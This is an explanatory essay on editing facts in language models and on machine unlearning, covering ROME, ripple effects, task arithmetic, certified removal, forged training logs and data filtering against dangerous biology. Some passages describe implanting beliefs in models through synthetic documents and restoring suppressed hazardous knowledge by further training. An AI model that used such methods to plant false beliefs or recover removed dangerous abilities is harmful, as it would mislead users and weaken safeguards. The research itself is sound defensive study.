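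The usual evaluation uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens. If it gets the first of four tokens wrong and the other three right, it scores 75%, although in use the first mistake could have made the later tokens wrong too. The evaluation also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. On a sample of 3,000 questions, ROME's success rate on Llama 3 8B was 95.4% with this cut-off and 47.8% when the answer ran until the model ended it. Some of these failures are less serious than others. One edited model gave the right name and then repeated it, while another correctly dated April Fools' Day to 1 April but added that it ends on 2 April.

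Yang and colleagues then applied 1,000 edits one after another. ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% on all three models. A fine-tuning method still averaged 40.5%, but seriously damaged unrelated answers. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit, which Yang and colleagues had not, on Llama 3 8B Instruct. AlphaEdit scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% when the model had to produce the exact answer by itself.

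Gu and colleagues also asked edited models to choose between the old answer and the new one. Models that had written the new answer often failed to choose it. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and conclude that the edits had not replaced the old memory. The failures could also occur because seeing the old answer in the question makes a model more likely to give it. An edit that fails for this reason is still unreliable, because users often mention outdated facts in their questions.

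Teacher forcing can also weaken an edit that inserts facts from a whole passage. The earlier text makes later facts easy to predict, so the model may barely learn them. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes how models edited this way struggle to recall such facts without the passage.

If an edit fully changed a fact in a model, the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact would change too. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and no longer count it among Seattle's landmarks. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), by Cohen and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of such implied facts and found that prominent editing methods often failed on them. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that models did worst on questions that combine two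 facts, and that performance generally falls as the number of steps increases. On the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

The memory model gives one reason for these failures. ROME changes the value stored for "Space Needle" and has no step for finding other facts to update. If the key for "Seattle" barely overlaps with the edited one, the model will still list the Space Needle among Seattle's landmarks. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. An edit should affect some keys that don't overlap with the edited one and spare others that do, but the rank-one formula doesn't distinguish the keys that should be affected from those that shouldn't.

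Training on many documents that assume the new fact can also change these other facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that fine-tuning on documents written by a language model often implanted beliefs that behaved like genuine knowledge, while direct edits to the weights did not. Implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

### Adding one change to another

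Engineers also make larger changes by addition. They fine-tune a model separately on tasks A and B, subtract the original weights from each result, and add both differences to the original model. In general, there is no reason for this to work. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1. Raising either weight to 2 adds 1 to the multiplier, but raising both adds 3 rather than 2.

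Ortiz-Jimenez (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, found that addition works in vision–language models to the extent that they have a property called weight disentanglement. On inputs from task A, a disentangled model with both changes behaves as if it had only the change for A, and likewise for B. If the model is nearly linear in its weights, the two changes t_A and t_B alter the output at input x by about

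∇f(x) · t_A + ∇f(x) · t_B

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For inputs from task A, the second term must be zero. This is the same kind of condition as having no overlap between keys, but for the whole network. Linearity alone is not enough, because it makes the effects add up without confining each one to its own task. In practice, fine-tuning a linearised version of the model made disentanglement stronger.

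Disentanglement arises during pre-training, but how it arises is an open question, according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025). *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that a certain condition is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes certain weight vectors perpendicular. The condition is hard to impose directly, so the paper's method encourages perpendicular weight vectors instead, which improved results in its experiments. An engineer who combines two changes still has to test the combined model.

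### What testing can establish

To guarantee an edit in advance, we would need to know every part of the network that contributes to the old fact, including parts that matter only for unusual questions. Causal tracing measures which activations carry a fact for a given prompt, but Hase and colleagues found experimentally that this does not tell us where to edit. We don't know whether a fact usually has one location or several. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature, so it is unclear what we should look for. Even if we knew exactly how an edit changed one layer, we would need a theory of the later layers to predict which answers would change on untested inputs.

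A held-out test can still put an upper bound on how often an edited model fails on a particular kind of question. If 3,000 questions drawn at random from one source produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that source is below 0.1%. The model has to write its answers without help, and engineers have to repeat the test after the last edit, because later edits can undo earlier ones.

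A tester who asks an edited model only direct questions about the Space Needle will miss that the model still lists it among Seattle's landmarks. A single prompt that brings back the old answer proves that the model can still produce it, but no finite number of passed tests can prove that every trace of the old fact is gone.

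## Can unlearning be proved?

Developers sometimes need to show that a model has unlearned something. This may be particular data, such as one person's photographs, or a body of knowledge, such as the biology behind weapons, which the model may have pieced together from thousands of documents. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two corresponding aims: removal, which takes away the influence of chosen training data on the weights, and suppression, which makes chosen content less likely to appear in the outputs. A proof needs a precise definition of success, and so far only removal has a widely used one.

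### Matching a model that never saw the data

Unlearning is exact if it produces the same model, or the same distribution of models, as training without the deleted data. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation, in which developers divide the data into shards, train one network on each and combine their predictions. With ten shards, deleting one example means retraining only one network. But developers have to set this up before training, and each network learns from less data.

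Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, which two tolerances describe. For every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. Suppose an observer thinks at first that retraining and unlearning are equally likely. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, looking at the weights can make the observer at most 73% sure of either. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 52%. δ allows for rare outcomes that reveal more.

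### Deleting an example from a simple model

For some models, we can calculate the effect of deleting an example without retraining. Let w be the weights that minimise the total loss. The gradients of all the examples add up to zero there, so if g is the gradient of the example we want to delete, the others add up to −g. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature to estimate where the new minimum is. If H is the Hessian of the remaining loss, the new weights are

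w − H⁻¹(−g) = w + H⁻¹g

Minimising the sum of ½(w − x)² over the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives their mean, 4. For the number 10, the gradient g is 4 − 10 = −6. The other three numbers each contribute a curvature of 1, so H is 3. Deleting the 10 gives 4 − 6/3 = 2, which is exactly the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

The answer is exact because the loss is quadratic. Suppose we instead estimate the logarithm of the mean, using the convex loss e^u − xu, which is common for counts. The best u for all four numbers is ln 4, and g is still −6, but H is now 12. The step lowers u by 0.5, so the estimated mean becomes 2.43 instead of 2. Anyone who knows the method and the other three numbers can work out from 2.43 that the deleted number was 10, so a model can be close to the retrained one and still contain information about the deleted data.

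In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) use noise to hide the error left by the Newton step. During training, they add a term b·w to the loss, where b is a random vector. After the Newton step, the loss on the remaining data has a small gradient, r. The new weights exactly minimise the loss with b − r in place of b. If b varies much more than r, an observer can hardly tell whether the developer deleted the example this way or retrained without it using different noise. This gives an (ε, δ) guarantee, which Guo and colleagues call certified removal.

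The slopes add up over successive deletions, so the developer eventually has to retrain. In one test, Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise scenes, using features from a network trained on public images. Allowing for more than 10,000 deletions reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, while retraining took two minutes. Oddly shaped examples were harder to delete because they had more influence on the weights.

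A second Newton step reduces the error further, to an estimated mean of 2.04 in the example above. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that hiding the error significantly degrades the estimate after one step but not after two.

### Why the calculation fails for deep networks

The theorem by Guo and colleagues requires a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, so that there is only one minimum. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the path it takes.

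The problem appears in the earlier two-weight model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training it from zero on the input (1, 2) with target 5 led to the weights (1, 2), which predict 1 for the input (1, 0). If we add that input to the training set with target 3, training ends at (3, 1) instead. If we then use a Newton step to remove the added example, the weights don't change, because the model already fits the example and so its gradient is zero. The model still predicts the deleted label, 3, whereas retraining without the example would return the weights to (1, 2) and the prediction to 1.

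Statisticians call H⁻¹g an influence function and use it to estimate how much each example affects a model. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues found that these estimates often don't match the results of retraining neural networks. They showed that the estimates match much more closely how the network would change if we removed the example but kept the weights and predictions near their current values. In the two-weight model, removing the example this way also changes nothing.

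In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the most influential training texts were related to the model's answer more abstractly, and were sometimes in another language. The researchers checked their approximation on smaller networks against the quantity that Bae and colleagues had identified, rather than against full retraining. Their results are useful for studying what models learn from, but they don't prove that anything has been removed.

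In 2020, Aditya Golatkar, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto accounted for the training path by using the neural tangent kernel to calculate where training would end with and without the deleted data. They then shifted the weights by the difference and added noise. For the two-weight model, the shift gives exactly (1, 2), because the model is linear. Their experiments used small image datasets. In a network whose features change during training, the kernel calculation can be wrong, and we have no general bound on the error.

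### Hiding the whole model in noise

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the loss. The method first scales down the weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most a constant C. It then fine-tunes the network on the remaining data, limiting the size of each gradient and adding noise to every weight. After scaling, any two models are at most 2C apart, and the noise gradually hides which one the fine-tuning started from. The guarantee is relative to a model trained without the deleted data and then put through the same noisy steps.

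Koloskova and colleagues tested this on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. When they deleted a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero. Ordinary fine-tuning then brought it to 50% after 23 passes through the data, while retraining from scratch took 30. They take the quick recovery as a sign that useful information from the original model survived.

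Their own guarantee implies that the saving, if it is reliable, cannot come from what the original model had learned. The proof assumes nothing about the starting model except the length of its weight vector, so it also covers an untrained model. Suppose that, starting from the trained model, the process fails to reach 50% accuracy in 23 passes only 1% of the time. By the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning, it fails at most 2.7% of the time, plus δ, when it starts from an untrained one. The noise may provide a better starting point than the usual random weights. In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, each noisy step also halved the existing weights, so 30 steps shrank the original weights by a factor of about a billion.

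Proving unlearning while preserving more of the model would require a stability bound showing that the deleted data changed the weights only a little. The bounds by Hardt and colleagues are vacuous for ordinary deep learning. The lack of a theory of generalisation is therefore also an obstacle to certified unlearning.

Developers can guarantee stability by training with differential privacy, which adds enough noise that no single example has much effect on the model. Deleting one example then needs no further work, but the noise has to grow with the number of examples that people may want to delete. Koloskova and colleagues trained a small network this way on features from a public image model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its accuracy never exceeded 20%, even with a guarantee as loose as ε = 50. Their own method reached 60% in 32 passes, only slightly fewer than the 34 that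 retraining took.

Two papers try to limit the damage from noise. Differentially private training fixes the noise before anyone knows which example to delete, so *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) instead uses bounds for individual examples. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposes adding the noise to one subspace of the weights at a time. Koloskova and colleagues expect very large models to remain difficult, because noise does more damage when there are more weights.

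### Can an outsider check?

A correct proof of unlearning applies only to an algorithm, and the person who asked for the deletion cannot see whether the developer ran it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the weights cannot settle this, because training on different datasets can produce the same weights. For example, if a model is estimating a mean, a batch containing 1 and 10 gives the same gradient step as a batch containing 5 and 6.

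A training log may not prove unlearning either. A dishonest developer could replace each logged batch that contains the deleted example with another that produces almost the same step. An inspector who reran the steps would find that they matched the log within rounding error, even though the developer had not changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that a developer can claim only to have used a particular algorithm, and that someone else has to audit the claim.

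Researchers disagree about how practical forging is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) describes one reply that finds exact forging unrealistic when computers store numbers with fixed precision, and another that finds forging difficult and detectable. These replies strengthen the case for training logs as evidence, but they don't help someone who has only the final weights.

Thudi and colleagues also say that their argument invalidates approximate unlearning. This is convincing for definitions that only require the weights to be close to those of some retrained model, but less so for the (ε, δ) definition, which compares everything two algorithms might produce. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, provided someone verifies that the developer used them.

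### Is the knowledge gone or only suppressed?

Most unlearning methods for language models come with no certificate. Developers train the model to stop giving certain answers, then test whether it still gives them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal more strictly. By this definition, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same as if the organization had been founded in 1949, apart from the randomness of training.

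They then tested whether three unlearning methods had removed facts from Llama 3 8B or had only made them harder to access. For facts from pre-training, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy without supplying those facts to the model, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four answers scores 25%. If the original accuracy was 70%, for instance, recovering 88% of it would give about 62%, which is 81% of the original improvement over guessing.

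The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. A developer who tests unlearning only on recently added facts could overestimate how well it works. As with edits, passing one test does not prove that the information is gone. The recovery test also requires facts that the model can't infer from one another, so it does not cover skills such as programming.

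In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, but further training still quickly restored the unwanted ability. When they instead trained a new network with random initial weights to imitate an unlearned model, it learned the wanted behaviour without the hidden ability. A model's existing weights can therefore retain an unwanted ability even when it has been trained to copy the outputs of an ideal model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that these experiments used models with at most 500 million weights and at most 500 steps of further training.

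### Leaving the data out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent language models from ever acquiring the knowledge. They filtered out documents related to dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version passed suspicious documents to a small classifier, and filtering this way took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

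They tested for dangerous knowledge using harmless questions as a proxy. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set, so they used stricter subsets that were harder to game. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as methods that modify a trained model could withstand.

One of those methods is circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text. On multiple-choice questions, it suppressed the knowledge slightly better than filtering did, as long as nobody changed the model. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly removed its effect, while the same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Testing only the unchanged models would have favoured the less durable method.

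Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two, although no combination withstood every attack they tried. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't repair an existing model.

The approaches therefore offer quite different kinds of assurance:

| Approach | What it assures | What it leaves open |
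|---|---|---|
| Retraining, in full or by shard | The deleted data did not affect the new weights | What the model can infer from the remaining data |
| Newton step with noise | An (ε, δ) guarantee for regularised linear models | Deep networks that learned their features from the deleted data |
| Noisy fine-tuning | An (ε, δ) guarantee for any network | Whether it preserves anything that retraining would not |
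| Suppression in a trained model | Good results on the tests that developers ran | Whether the knowledge is still in the weights |
| Filtering before training | The model never saw the documents that the filter caught | Documents the filter missed, and information in prompts |

### What unlearning cannot do for law and policy

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Lawyers still debate how this right applies to trained models. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppressing outputs will probably not satisfy a law that requires developers to remove data, because the data may still affect the weights.

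Removal, in turn, doesn't guarantee anything about outputs. A model retrained without any pictures of Spiderman might still draw him by generalising from other pictures. A model that never saw a person's medical records might correctly guess their health from a few details in the prompt and what it learned about similar people. To rule this out in advance, we would need to predict how the model generalises from the remaining data. Developers could delete more, but they would have to decide whether to also delete photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, or everything about comic books.

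Copyright law adds another difficulty, because American courts ask whether a copy is "substantially similar" to the original, and nobody can turn that judgement into a rule that a program could apply. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so the overall system may still need information that developers have removed from the model.

Unlearning also cannot control what people do with harmless-looking outputs. Bogen and colleagues doubt that it will ever deliver full legal compliance, though they think it can support some policy aims. They want judges and policymakers to expect imperfect results even from a developer's best efforts.
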